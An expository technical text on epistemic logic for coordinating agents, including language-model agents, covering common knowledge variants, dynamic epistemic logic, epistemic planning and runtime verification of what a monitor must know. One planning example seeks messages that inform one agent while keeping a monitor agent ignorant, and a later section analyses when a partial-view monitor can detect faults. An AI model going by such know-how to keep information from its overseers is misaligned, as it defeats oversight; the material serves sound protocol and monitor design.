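Many joint actions don't have to be exactly simultaneous. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) matches looser kinds of coordination to weaker kinds of common knowledge. Ordinary common knowledge of φ is the greatest solution of X ↔ E(φ ∧ X), where E means "everyone knows". Each weaker kind replaces E with a condition that is easier to achieve.

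*ε-common knowledge* replaces "everyone knows" with "within some interval of length ε that includes now, each agent knows at some moment". It lets agents coordinate actions that happen at most ε apart. If messages always arrive within ε, A can send "switch now" and act immediately, and B can act when it receives the message. Halpern and Moses compare this to distributed databases, where sites commit a transaction at slightly different times and their records briefly disagree. A and B can work this way if the application can retry queries that fail during the gap.

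For *eventual common knowledge*, the replacement is "each agent knows at some time during the run". This supports the requirement that if one agent acts, the others eventually act too. Messages must be guaranteed to arrive, but there need be no limit on the delay. If messages can be lost for good, even this is impossible. Halpern and Moses show that under any protocol guaranteeing that the second general eventually attacks if the first does, neither ever attacks.

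If A keeps resending a message until B replies, and losses are independent, the probability that no copy ever arrives is zero. Modellers can exclude runs in which every copy is lost by assuming fairness, which Halpern (2018) describes in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* as the condition that a message sent infinitely often eventually arrives. This makes eventual common knowledge possible, but not ε-common knowledge, because there is no limit on how many attempts A may need.

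*Timestamped common knowledge* replaces "everyone knows" in the definition of common knowledge with "each agent knows at time T on its own clock". This supports rules like "switch at 02:00". How close together the agents act depends on how closely their clocks agree. If the clocks always agree, timestamped common knowledge at T is ordinary common knowledge, and if they differ by at most ε, it implies ε-common knowledge. A step number or protocol phase can also serve as the clock.

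Gonczarowski and Moses tie knowledge to events instead of clock times. In their version of common knowledge, when A sends a message, it knows that B, on receiving it, will know that A knew its content when sending it, and so on without end. They prove that sending and receiving a message produce this kind of common knowledge of its content if and only if every run contains both events or neither, regardless of when they occur.

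In one example, two generals want to attack at sundown, and each must start preparing at least an hour before. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions are good and sends a messenger, who always arrives but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, so common knowledge in the usual sense doesn't arise until sundown, when it's too late to prepare. But the first general can start preparing when the messenger leaves, and the second when the messenger arrives. This version of common knowledge suits agents that act when they process a message and share no clock, provided that every message gets through.

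If messages can be permanently lost, the agents have to rely on probabilistic beliefs instead of common knowledge. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) uses *common p-belief*, where p is a probability. We write r instead because p already stands for the approval. A fact φ is common r-belief at a point if some event F holds there and, whenever F holds, every agent assigns probability at least r to both φ and F.

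Suppose A sends B one message about the approval, with the usual 10% chance of loss, and let F be "the message arrived". When F holds, B is certain of both F and the approval, while A is certain of the approval and assigns F probability 0.9. The approval is therefore common 0.9-belief after a single delivered message, and sending five copies raises the level from 0.9 to 0.99999. If the agents act on this belief, one may still act without the other, but A knows how small that risk is.

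### The electronic mail game

Even many levels of nested knowledge can be much less useful than common knowledge. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example. In terms of the running example, two players each choose whether to keep the old table layout or switch to the new one. Switching is the right choice with probability below one half, and only player 1 learns whether it is. If it is, player 1's computer automatically sends a message, player 2's computer automatically confirms it, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent. If both make the right choice, each gains M. A player who switches alone loses L, which is more than M. All other outcomes are worth nothing.

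In the equilibrium where player 1 keeps the old layout when that is right, neither player ever switches, however many messages arrive. If player 2 has received nothing, it is more likely that switching is wrong than that the first message got lost, so player 2 keeps the old layout. If player 1 has sent one message and received no reply, either the message got lost or the reply did. With a 10% loss rate, these have probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that player 2 received nothing, and so won't switch, is therefore 0.1/0.19, or 53%. Since L is greater than M, player 1 doesn't switch either. The same reasoning applies to player 2 after one message, to player 1 after two, and so on. Even after twenty delivered messages, which give the players twenty levels of knowledge, both keep the old layout.

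In the earlier result, one message is enough for common 0.9-belief because B isn't supposed to reply, so A learns nothing from silence and can still be 90% sure that the message arrived. In Rubinstein's game, each player expects a reply, so its absence makes it more likely than not that the player's last message got lost. A protocol over a lossy channel should therefore fix the number of messages in advance and specify which one triggers each action.

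According to *Faulty Communication*, a follow-up paper, the result also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players, as long as the players never all meet. Gonczarowski and Moses's event-based definition doesn't change the result either, because message delivery isn't guaranteed.

### How systems get common knowledge in practice

People and computers reach agreements even though this seems to require common knowledge, which seems impossible to attain. This is partly because a weaker form of common knowledge is often enough. Fagin and his coauthors also point out that the impossibility depends on how finely the model divides time. If a model counts time only in rounds, and each round is long enough for every message to arrive, the model treats everyone as receiving a broadcast at the same time, and its content becomes common knowledge.

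To check whether such a coarse model is adequate, they ask whether a finer model meets the same requirements. Suppose each muddy child takes 8 to 10 milliseconds to hear and understand a sentence, and the father waits for every answer before asking again. The children then give the same answers as in the model with rounds, so the coarse model is adequate. It would not be adequate if the children had to answer at exactly the same instant. If queries must not run between A's action and B's, a violation could go unnoticed in a model with one-second rounds, unless the database blocks queries during the switch.

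Consensus protocols often use rounds in this way, and model checkers can partly automate their analysis. In *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange*, Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues (2025) study agents that must all choose the same value in the same round even though some may crash. The agents have synchronised clocks and a known limit on message delay. In one protocol, FloodSet, agents keep passing on the values they have seen. If at most t agents can crash, at least one of the first t + 1 rounds has no crash, and in that round all surviving agents end up with the same set of values. Every agent can count rounds, so they all know when this must have happened. Alpturer and colleagues prove that the earliest n agents can safely decide is after t + 1 or n − 1 rounds, whichever is smaller. If up to three of four agents may crash, the agents can therefore decide after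 three rounds instead of the usual four.

### When a shared transcript is enough

Frameworks for language-model agents often put all messages into one transcript that every agent reads. This can give the agents common knowledge, which private messages usually can't. In the synchronous models of *Common Knowledge in Interaction Structures* (2009), common knowledge of a positive fact, one stated without negation, requires communication to the whole group.

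An entry in the transcript is common knowledge at a given step if the agents share a step number and, in every run where the entry exists, every agent has it in its context at that step. A framework meets these conditions if it works in rounds and gives every agent the full transcript before any agent acts. The proof is the same as for the generals, since whenever the entry is in the transcript, every agent knows that it is.

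These conditions can easily fail. The framework may shorten the transcript or summarise it separately for each agent, or an agent may continue after a timeout without the latest entries. If B might have missed an entry and A can't tell, the entry isn't common knowledge between them, even if B has read it. In a larger group, one agent in B's position is enough to prevent the entry from being common knowledge among the whole group.

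Many frameworks run agents one at a time, so when A posts entry 12, B hasn't read it yet. If every agent is guaranteed to read entry 12 before doing anything that depends on it, the entry is still timestamped common knowledge, with the entry number serving as the clock. That is enough for a rule like "after reading entry 12, use the new layout", but not for coordinating two actions at the same moment.

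Instructions that a framework gives each agent separately are also common knowledge in the model if the framework always gives every agent the same text. If agents sometimes get different instructions, the text has to state who else received it. Otherwise, each agent knows its own instructions but not whether the others received them too. Experiments on coordination are needed to show whether language models actually use such knowledge.

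### Can agents agree to disagree?

Agents that share a transcript can also see each other's estimates. If A thinks a change is safe with probability 0.9 and B thinks 0.6, Robert Aumann's agreement theorem (1976) implies that they should not keep disagreeing if they are ideally rational. Suppose two agents start with the same prior probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule on what each has observed. If their resulting probabilities for an event H are common knowledge between them, those probabilities are equal.

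To prove this, let q₁ and q₂ be the two agents' probabilities for H, and let S be the set of states reachable from the actual state by a series of steps, each between two states that at least one agent cannot tell apart. S consists of whole groups of states that agent 1 cannot tell apart. Because q₁ is common knowledge, agent 1 assigns H probability q₁ in each of these groups. The probability of H given S is an average over the groups, so it is also q₁. The same argument for agent 2 shows that this probability is q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

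Two agents can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Suppose there are four equally likely states, and H is true in states 1 and 4. A can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and B can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. In state 1, A assigns H probability 1/2 and B assigns it 1/3. A announces 1/2, which gives B no information because A would announce 1/2 in any state. B announces 1/3, which rules out state 4. Each now knows the other's estimate, and they still disagree. But if the state were 3, A would now know that H is false and lower its estimate to 0. So when A announces 1/2 again, B can rule out state 3 and also moves to 1/2.

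In *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Konigsberg argues that language-model agents don't fit Aumann's agreement theorem well, even though they share much of their training data and can read each other's outputs. A model's closest equivalent to a prior is in its weights, which differ between models even if the training data is the same. Models can also contradict themselves when someone rephrases a question. Konigsberg's main argument, however, is that these models don't have the kind of beliefs the theorem requires. They assign probabilities to sequences of text, not to states of the world, and two copies with the same prompt can give different answers purely because of random sampling. He calls this "pseudo-disagreement" to distinguish it from disagreement that shows one agent has evidence the other lacks.

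One objection is that researchers have found internal representations in these models that track whether statements are true. Konigsberg replies that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing anything, and that a model's output need not report what it represents internally. Another objection is that disagreement between differently trained models carries information. He answers that this information is about the models, not the world.

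A model's answer can be evidence whether or not the model has beliefs, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make independent errors, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If both models answer yes, the probability that yes is correct rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If they disagree, it is 50%. Real models often make the same mistakes, which weakens this evidence but doesn't eliminate it.

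The argument about identical prompts also doesn't cover A and B, which have different information because only A has read the approval record. A designer can use one probability distribution over runs to calculate the probability of H given each agent's local state. Aumann's theorem applies to these calculated probabilities whatever the models believe, but not to a percentage that a model writes in the transcript, which may not equal the calculated one. If A and B disagree, exchanging the records and test results they have seen is therefore more reliable than exchanging percentages until they match.

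### Matching the requirement to the goal

The table lists the least knowledge that each kind of coordination requires and a channel that can provide it.

| Coordination goal | Knowledge required | A channel that can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| B acts only if the change has approval | B knows p | Any channel, but B must wait until a message arrives |
| A acts only after B has learned of the approval | A knows that B knows p | Any channel with acknowledgements, but A must wait for one |
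| Several agents act in a fixed order | Nested knowledge, one level per action | Any channel, with a message from each agent to the next |
| If one agent acts, the others do so sooner or later | Eventual common knowledge | Guaranteed delivery, with any delay |
| All agents act within ε of each other | ε-common knowledge | Guaranteed delivery to all agents within ε of each other |
| Each agent acts at time or step T on its own clock | Timestamped common knowledge | Guaranteed delivery before any agent reaches T |
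| Each agent that acts is at least r sure that the other does too | Common r-belief (common p-belief in the literature) | A lossy channel with a known loss rate and a fixed number of messages |
| All agents act at the same instant | Common knowledge | A shared clock and guaranteed delivery by a known time |

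## Modelling how messages change what agents know

To check a requirement against a channel, we need all the runs that the protocol can produce, and writing them out by hand becomes laborious after a few messages. Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) is a way to compute them. The modeller describes the situation before a message and, separately, the message itself, including what each agent can observe about it. A fixed rule then combines the two into a model of the situation afterwards.

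Jan Plaza published the first logic of this kind in 1989, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. It covered only messages that reach everyone. In 1998 Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Slawomir Solecki found a general way to treat messages that look different to different agents, and most later work builds on theirs.

### Public announcements

A public announcement is a message that every agent receives, and it is common knowledge that they all receive it. We model the announcement of φ by deleting every world where φ is false and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In the two-world model, the change has approval (p) in world u but not in world v. Announcing p deletes v, so p becomes common knowledge among A, B and M.

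The formula [φ!]ψ means that if φ is true, then ψ is true after the announcement of φ. The central law for knowledge is

[φ!]K_i ψ ↔ (φ → K_i [φ!]ψ).

In words, a true announcement of φ leads agent i to know ψ exactly when i already knows that ψ would be true after such an announcement. Logicians call this a reduction axiom because it moves the announcement inside the knowledge operator, closer to the plain facts. An announcement doesn't change a plain fact q, so it can be removed once it applies directly to q, where [φ!]q is equivalent to φ → q. *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi, 2026) lists similar axioms for "not" and "and". Together, these axioms translate any claim about knowledge after a message into a claim about the situation before it.

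Suppose A announces r, "the ticket is closed", and we want to know whether B will then know p. The axioms give

[r!]K_B p ↔ (r → K_B [r!]p) ↔ (r → K_B(r → p)).

So B learns of the approval from the closed ticket only if B already knows that a closed ticket implies approval. If B might not know this, A should announce p directly.

The translation doesn't extend to common knowledge. *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (Baltag, Moss and Solecki, 1999) shows that once a language can express common knowledge, some formulas with announcements have no equivalent formula without announcements.

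### Three muddy children

The muddy children puzzle, which researchers also give to language models, consists entirely of public announcements. Suppose all three children are muddy. We can write each world as three digits, one per child, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. There are eight worlds, and a child cannot tell two of them apart if they differ only in that child's own digit.

| Announcement | Worlds it deletes | Worlds left |
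|---|---|---|
| None yet | none | 8 |
| Father: at least one of you is muddy | 000 | 7 |
| Children, first round: none of us knows | 100, 010, 001 | 4 |
| Children, second round: none of us knows | 110, 101, 011 | 1 |

In world 100, the first child sees two clean foreheads and can't tell 100 from 000 until the father speaks. His announcement removes 000, so in 100 that child would then know it was muddy. "None of us knows" is therefore false at 100, and announcing it removes 100, along with 010 and 001 for the same reason. In world 110, the first child's only alternative was 010, which the first round removed, so that child would now know too. The second round therefore removes 110, 101 and 011. Only 111 remains, and all three children answer yes in the third round.

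The result depends on who speaks. In a variant by Baltag and colleagues, two children are muddy, and only those two answer. Their first "I don't know" deletes only the two worlds in which one of the speakers is the only muddy child. The world in which only the silent child is muddy stays, because neither speaker would know the answer there. This leaves 5 of the 7 worlds, and then 1 after the two speakers announce that they now know. An agent that times out in a round of questions is like the silent child, so treating its silence as "I don't know" deletes too many worlds.

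### Event models and the product update

Most messages between agents are not public. To describe them, Baltag, Moss and Solecki used the same kind of structure for events as for situations. An event model consists of:

- a set of events that may be taking place;
- for each agent, a relation linking the events that the agent cannot tell apart;
- for each event, a precondition, which is a formula that must be true for the event to happen.

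The *product update* combines a possible-worlds model with an event model. The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) of a world w and an event e whose precondition is true at w. An agent cannot tell (w, e) from (v, f) exactly when it cannot tell w from v and cannot tell e from f. The plain facts at (w, e) are those at w. Extended versions also let events change facts, which is necessary for modelling an action like making the database change. A public announcement is an event model with a single event.

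After several updates, each world consists of an initial world and a list of the events since then, so repeated updates build the runs of the protocol. The rule also implies perfect recall, because an agent that could tell w from v can still tell (w, e) from (v, f), whatever e and f are. DEL therefore errs on the side of caution when used to check secrecy requirements, but it can overstate what an agent with a short context window knows.

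An event model doesn't need to account for what the agents already know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ann, who may have looked at Bob's card while he was out of the room. The event model includes an event in which she sees a white card, although Bob knows that his card is red. This does no harm because no world in the current model meets that event's precondition. A designer can therefore write one event model for each type of message and reuse it throughout the protocol. The model checker SMCDEL can carry out the updates.

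### Three ways for A to inform B

Suppose that the change has approval and A informs B of it. The outcome depends on what M perceives.

If all three agents see the message and its content, there is one event, with precondition p. Only world u satisfies p, so the updated model has one world, and p is common knowledge.

Now suppose A tells B *whether* p, and M sees only that a message passed. We model this as two events, "yes" with precondition p and "no" with precondition ¬p, which A and B can tell apart but M can't. The new worlds are (u, yes) and (v, no), joined only by M's line. M doesn't know whether p, but B knows whether p in both worlds, so M knows that B knows.

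The general form of the reduction axiom gives the same result without drawing the model. It requires the agent to know that ψ would hold after every event that it cannot tell from the actual one:

[e]K_i ψ ↔ (pre(e) → K_i [f]ψ for every event f that i cannot tell from e).

For M and the event "yes", this means M must know [yes]p and [no]p beforehand. The first is trivially true. The second amounts to ¬p → p, which is equivalent to p. So M knows p after the message only if it knew p already.

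In the third version, M doesn't suspect any message. The events are "tell", with precondition p, and "nothing", which can happen in any world. M takes "tell" for "nothing" but not the reverse, so M's arrow between the two events runs only from "tell" to "nothing". The update produces three worlds: (u, tell), (u, nothing) and (v, nothing). From the actual world, (u, tell), M's arrows lead only to the other two, and in both of them B doesn't know whether p. M therefore falsely believes that B doesn't know whether p.

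M avoids the false belief if the model has three events, "yes", "no" and "nothing", and M cannot tell any of them apart. This is equivalent to an example from Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi in which Anne may or may not have read a letter, and Bob cannot tell which. The update produces four worlds, and M considers all of them possible, so it doesn't know whether B knows.

| What M perceives | Worlds afterwards | M's view of B |
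|---|---|---|
| The message and its content | 1 | M knows that B knows p |
| That A told B whether p, but not the answer | 2 | M knows that B knows whether p |
| Nothing, and M suspects nothing | 3 | M falsely believes that B doesn't know whether p |
| Nothing, but M allows for a message | 4 | M doesn't know whether B knows |

### Choosing an event model for a channel

The second version hides p from M only because A sends a message whatever the answer is. If A writes only when the change has approval, M can infer p from the traffic alone, as in the earlier example of encrypted messages. So the preconditions must describe when A sends a message as well as what the message contains.

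Modelling a direct message over a channel that can lose it requires three events: "arrived" and "lost", both with precondition p, and "silence", with precondition ¬p. A cannot tell "arrived" from "lost", and B cannot tell "lost" from "silence". Combining these events with the two-world model gives exactly the three worlds w1, w2 and w3 of the lost-message model.

A broadcast is a public announcement only if it meets the same conditions that make an entry in a shared transcript common knowledge. If B may miss a message, the model needs separate events for "B received it" and "B missed it", which the other agents cannot tell apart. Without the second event, the agents in the model have common knowledge that the real agents lack.

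When messages are logged, sending a message and M's reading of the log entry are separate events, because M learns of the message only by reading the entry. Suppose M considered it possible that A had sent a message, so the model has four worlds. M then reads an entry recording that A answered B's question, but not what the answer was. If everyone sees M read it, we can treat the entry as a public announcement that B knows whether p. The announcement deletes the two worlds in which A sent nothing and leaves the two worlds of the second version. If M reads the log unobserved, we need an event model in which A and B cannot distinguish "M read the entry" from "nothing happened".

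If we start from the third version instead, the log entry leaves M with no possible worlds, because M considers only the two where A sent nothing and the entry deletes both. Baltag and colleagues found the same anomaly in an example where one of three children sleeps while the other two confer, then hears them announce something they could have learned only by conferring. A monitor that reads logs should therefore always allow for messages it hasn't seen.

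Adding layers of suspicion quickly enlarges the model. In another of their scenarios, the child only pretends to sleep and suspects that the others are whispering, while the others believe she is asleep. A single exchange increases the model from 7 worlds to 24.

### Announcements that make themselves false

Publicly announcing a plain fact makes it common knowledge, but announcing a statement about knowledge does not always make that statement common knowledge. Suppose A announces "the change has approval and B doesn't know it" (p ∧ ¬K_B p). The statement is true at u, but the announcement deletes v, so B now knows p and the statement is false. In the muddy children puzzle, "none of us knows" is also true when the children say it in the second round and false immediately afterwards.

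Agents can easily send such messages. For example, if B reads "B hasn't heard about the approval yet" in the channel, B learns about the approval. If a framework stores the message's content as a lasting fact, later readers find a false record, even though the message was true when sent. Adding a time solves this, because "at step 4, B hadn't heard about the approval" stays true.

It also helps to know which true statements stay true after they are announced. Belardinelli and Zhang (2026) recall in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that a statement does if it is built from plain facts and their negations using only "and", "or" and statements of what agents believe. The same holds for knowledge, so "B knows p" stays true. The rule doesn't cover "B does *not* know p", but when p is a plain fact, that statement also stays true, because B learns nothing new from the announcement.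 It becomes false if A announces p along with it.

### Messages that contradict what an agent believes

In the earlier example of the old copy, someone has withdrawn the approval, so the actual world is v, but B considers only u possible. If A announces ¬p, the update deletes u, and B has no possible world left. An agent believes whatever is true at every world it considers possible, so with no such worlds, B believes everything, including p and ¬p. Belardinelli and Zhang describe the same problem with Alice, who believes she locked her office and then hears from Bob that the door is open.

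A safety check can pass when it should fail if B's beliefs are inconsistent. B then believes everything, including p, so it trivially satisfies a rule that it makes the change only if it *believes* p. A requirement about belief therefore needs a second condition, that B's beliefs are consistent.

The formula [p!]ψ covers only true announcements. At v, where p is false, it holds for every ψ, so we can't use it to work out what happens if A announces p by mistake. To model that, we need two events, a true message with precondition p and a false one with precondition ¬p, and B must take both for the true one. If B had no information before, a false message leaves it believing p, and a later correction deletes its last possible world. If B already knew that the change had no approval, the false message itself deletes B's last possible world.

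The simplest repair is to include the possible errors in the model from the start. If every agent always considers the actual world and the actual event possible, then after the update it still considers the actual outcome possible, so it has at least one world left. For B, this means including worlds where its copy is old and events where A's message is false. B then knows less, but it can accept corrections. To represent mistaken agents, the modeller has to change the update rule.

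One established approach ranks worlds by plausibility. An agent believes what is true at the worlds it finds most plausible, but does not rule out the others. Suppose B initially ranks u, where p is true, above v, where p is false. The message "the approval has been withdrawn" is modelled by ranking the event with precondition ¬p above the event with precondition p. The ranking of events takes priority over the old ranking of worlds, so v now ranks above u, and B believes ¬p without contradiction.

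But rankings can't represent every change. Belardinelli and Zhang consider the message that something *might* be false, such as "the approval may have been withdrawn". It should make B stop believing p without coming to believe ¬p, so u and v should end up equally plausible. If the message ranks one event above the other, one world ends up more plausible. If it ranks the events equally, the old ranking still holds and u remains more plausible than v. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that no event model with plausibility rankings, however complicated, can produce the tie.

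The paper's solution adds worlds instead of reordering them. If an agent believes φ and hears that φ might be false, it starts to consider every world in the model where φ is false. If it doesn't believe φ, nothing changes. In the example, B starts to consider v as well as u and suspends judgement. A second version handles private warnings, so A can warn B that the approval may have lapsed while M notices nothing and still believes that B is confident.

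Adding *every* such world can remove more beliefs than necessary. Suppose B also believes that the tests have passed, and the model contains a world where the approval is missing and the tests have not passed. The warning about the approval adds that world too, so B stops believing that the tests have passed, even though the warning was not about the tests.

*A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) examines how all agents' beliefs should change when one agent gains a new belief. The paper starts from the AGM postulates, a well-known set of conditions for rational belief change by a single agent, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. These include the conditions that the agent believes the new information afterwards and that its beliefs are consistent if the information is. Thielscher and Son extend the postulates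 to many agents and give a simple operation that satisfies them all. If the new belief is consistent with the agent's old ones, the operation just adds it. Otherwise, it starts again from a model where all agents believe only logical truths, and adds the new belief to that.

Correcting B in this way would also erase what A and M believe. The postulates allow this, and Thielscher and Son themselves call the operation too strong for practical use. They also use event models to define a less drastic operation. When B learns that p is false, this operation changes each world that B considers possible just enough to make p false, and the other agents notice nothing. B still believes that the tests have passed, provided that no rule in the model links the tests to the approval.

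These methods differ in which other beliefs an agent keeps after a correction. A specification that allows false beliefs therefore has to state which method it uses, although running agents may not follow any of them.

### Agents that overlook part of a message

The product update assumes that agents take in everything they receive, but a language model may overlook part of a message. Suppose A writes "the change has approval, and the approval lapses at noon", and B takes in only the first half. An epistemic model that treats this as an ordinary message represents B as knowing when the approval lapses, but B can't act on that information because it missed it.

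*A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl, 2025) adds statements of the form "agent i pays attention to whether q", using "attention" in the psychological sense, not the neural network sense. An agent learns only the parts of an event that it attends to, and believes the event had no other parts. B therefore learns p and believes that the message didn't mention when the approval lapses. B's mistake is like M's in the third version, but concerns only half of the message.

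In the main example, Ann reviews a job application. She attends to the research record but not to contributions to diversity, and she believes she attends to everything. An AI agent has read the whole application and reasons about what she may have missed. In a protocol, M could do the same for B by checking which parts of a message B's later actions depend on.

Older models of attention needed a separate event for every combination of what the message reveals and who attends to which part. With k agents and n revealed facts, there are (1 + 2^k)^n events, which is 25 for two agents and two facts, and 729 for three agents and three facts. Belardinelli and colleagues instead attach conditions to the links between events. For example, B's link leads from the full message to the version without the deadline only if B attends to the approval and not to the deadline. The resulting models can be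 exponentially smaller and are just as expressive.

Their logic also covers attention to more complex statements, including statements about what other agents believe or attend to. It can represent an agent that attends to a claim when one colleague makes it but not when another does. But the logic only shows what follows from a given pattern of attention, so finding out what a particular language model overlooks requires testing that model.

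### Finding a sequence of messages

Designers can use epistemic planning to find a sequence of messages that achieves a goal, rather than check a sequence they already have. A planning problem consists of an initial model, an event model for each available action, and a goal formula about what agents should or should not know. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial model to one where the goal is true.

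Suppose B should learn that the change has approval, without M finding out:

K_B p ∧ ¬K_M p ∧ ¬K_M ¬p.

A can either broadcast p or tell B directly whether p. If A tells B directly, M sees only that a message passed. The broadcast achieves the first part of the goal but makes the second part permanently false, since M doesn't forget. The direct message achieves the whole goal in one step.

A planner can try all plans of one action, then all plans of two, and so on. This search eventually finds a plan if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. No algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists, so the problem is undecidable. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved this in 2011, and Guillaume Aucher and Bolander showed in 2013 that it is true even with two agents and actions that change no facts.

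Ordinary planning with a fixed list of facts has finitely many states, so a search eventually runs out of new ones. In epistemic planning, two worlds can agree on every fact and still differ in what agents know there. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025) point out in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* that models can therefore keep growing as a plan gets longer. This gives a model unlimited memory. For example, a chain of worlds linked alternately by A's and B's lines can store a number as its length. Suitable actions lengthen or shorten the chain by one, and preconditions about knowledge can test whether the number is zero. A machine with two such counters can carry out any computation. No algorithm can therefore always determine whether a plan exists, because it could also determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

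Several restrictions make the problem decidable:

- *Only public announcements.* Each announcement either deletes worlds or changes nothing. Starting from n worlds, at most n − 1 announcements have any effect, so there are finitely many plans to try.
- *Only one agent.* What a single agent knows comes down to which combinations of facts it considers possible, and a fixed list of facts allows only finitely many such sets.
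- *Preconditions about plain facts only, and no actions that change facts.* The order of the messages then makes no difference to the result, only how often each one occurs.
- *A maximum plan length.* With three kinds of message and at most five messages, there are 363 plans.

Tristan Charrier, Bastien Maubert and François Schwarzentruber proved in 2016 that the third restriction can't be relaxed much, because planning is already undecidable when preconditions contain two levels of nested knowledge. A rule like "A closes the request only if it knows that B knows p" has two levels, so a planner for a protocol with such rules generally needs a limit on the number of messages. This limit is rarely a serious problem, because a protocol that needs an unlimited number of messages is seldom practical.

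Even with a limit, the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. Planners therefore use heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal, so the search can try promising states first. Briglia and colleagues trained a graph neural network to make this estimate, since a possible-worlds model is already a graph, with worlds as nodes and the agents' relations as labelled links. For training data, they explored small problems and recorded each state's distance to the nearest goal.

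On problems that the network hadn't seen in training, a search with the learned heuristic examined an average of 64 states, compared with 242 for a blind search. These averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. But the learned heuristic solved only 59 of the 66 problems within ten minutes, while the blind search solved 61. Its typical solving time was about the same, at 1.0 seconds compared with 0.9. Briglia and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement partly to their program, which passes states to the network one at a time instead of in batches.

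A network trained on only two kinds of problem and tested on a wider range did less well against blind search. It examined fewer states (288 rather than 389) but took longer (4.1 seconds rather than 1.4). It did better against four hand-designed heuristics, solving 64 of 75 problems while they solved between 37 and 62.

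## Specifying what a monitor must know

A monitor's job is usually to notice when something goes wrong, whereas in the planning example A had to inform B without M finding out. Suppose M must detect every time B makes the change without approval. M sees only part of the traffic, so its designer must first check whether that part is enough. In *Runtime Verification*, lecture notes from April, Bollig (2026) turns this question into a formula about what M knows and shows how to build the monitor from it.

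### Formulas for detection and secrecy

The formulas need four operators for time:

- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- P φ: φ holds now or held at some earlier step. (Capital P has nothing to do with the approval p.)
- X^D φ: φ holds exactly D steps from now.

Let e be the fault, here B making the change without approval, and let s be an event that M must not find out about. M observes neither directly.

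| Property | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosability | G(e → F K_M P e) | Whenever a fault occurs, M eventually knows that one has occurred |
| Diagnosability within D steps | G(e → X^D K_M P e) | D steps after any fault, M knows that one has occurred |
| Opacity | G ¬K_M P s | M never knows that the secret event has occurred |

The operator P is needed because the fault is often over by the time M detects it. K_M e alone would require M to know that the fault is happening now. Bollig assumes perfect recall, so M never forgets a fault it has detected, and requiring M to know "D steps later" is equivalent to requiring it to know "within D steps".

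A designer can check these formulas before building M. Bollig proves that the version with a deadline holds exactly when a suitable alarm rule exists. Such a rule maps each sequence of observations to "alarm" or "no alarm", never gives a false alarm, and always gives the alarm from D steps after a fault. If the formula fails, no program for M will work, because there are two runs that look the same to M until D steps after the fault, and only one of them contains a fault. The designer then has to let M observe more, give it more time or change the system.

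A program can search for such a pair by stepping through two runs side by side. The search time grows only polynomially with the size of the system and with D.

If M meets the deadline, it also learns when no fault has occurred. In a run with no fault up to time k + D, M knows at time k + D that no fault occurred up to time k. Otherwise, M could not rule out another run with a fault at some time j ≤ k. In that other run, M knows about the fault by time j + D. M's observations are the same in both runs, so it would also know about a fault in the run that has none, which is impossible because whatever an agent knows is true.

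Opacity is harder to check because comparing two runs isn't enough. To refute it, the program must find a sequence of observations for which *every* compatible run contains the secret event. Bollig shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it with polynomial memory, but the known algorithms may need exponential time.

The formula for opacity prevents M from learning that s has occurred, but M may still learn that s has *not* occurred. This is acceptable if s is someone opening a confidential file. The earlier requirement was that M not find out whether the change has approval, which rules out learning either answer. That conflicts with M's new job, because if M knows that B made the change without approval, it knows that the change had no approval. One compromise is for the database to alert M to each violation and otherwise hide B's changes from it. M then learns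 about a missing approval only after B has broken the rule. If M could also see B's other changes, it could infer from the lack of an alert that they had approval.

### Four small systems

Bollig compares four systems in which the observer sees a normal signal, an alert or nothing at each step. In all four, the observer sees normal signals forever if no fault occurs. A fault can occur at most once, at any step, and the systems differ in what the observer sees from that step onwards.

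| System | Observations from the fault onwards | Diagnosable? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two normal signals, then alerts forever | Yes | 2 steps |
| 2 | Normal signals forever | No | – |
| 3 | One blank step, then normal signals forever | Yes | None |
| 4 | Normal signals for any finite number of steps, then alerts forever | Yes | No upper limit |

In System 1, alerts occur only after a fault, so the observer knows that a fault has occurred when it sees the first alert. In System 2, runs with and without a fault look identical to the observer, so it never knows that a fault has occurred.

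In System 3, the only evidence of the fault is a step at which the observer sees nothing. The observer can detect the fault because it registers every step, including blank ones. If it registered only signals, it would see the same sequence with or without the fault, and the system would no longer be diagnosable. The observer also needs memory to keep its knowledge of the fault after the next normal signal.

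In System 4, an alert follows every fault, so the observer always finds out eventually. But for any deadline D, some run shows normal signals for more than D steps after the fault. The system therefore satisfies the first formula in the earlier table but fails the second for every D.

This gap between "eventually" and "by a deadline" arises because Bollig models systems as Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite graph of states in which an infinite path counts as a run only if it visits certain marked states infinitely often. After the fault, System 4 can stay in a state that produces normal signals for any finite time, but this condition excludes paths that stay there forever. If every infinite path counted as a run, one run would have a fault followed by normal signals forever, and the system would not be diagnosable.

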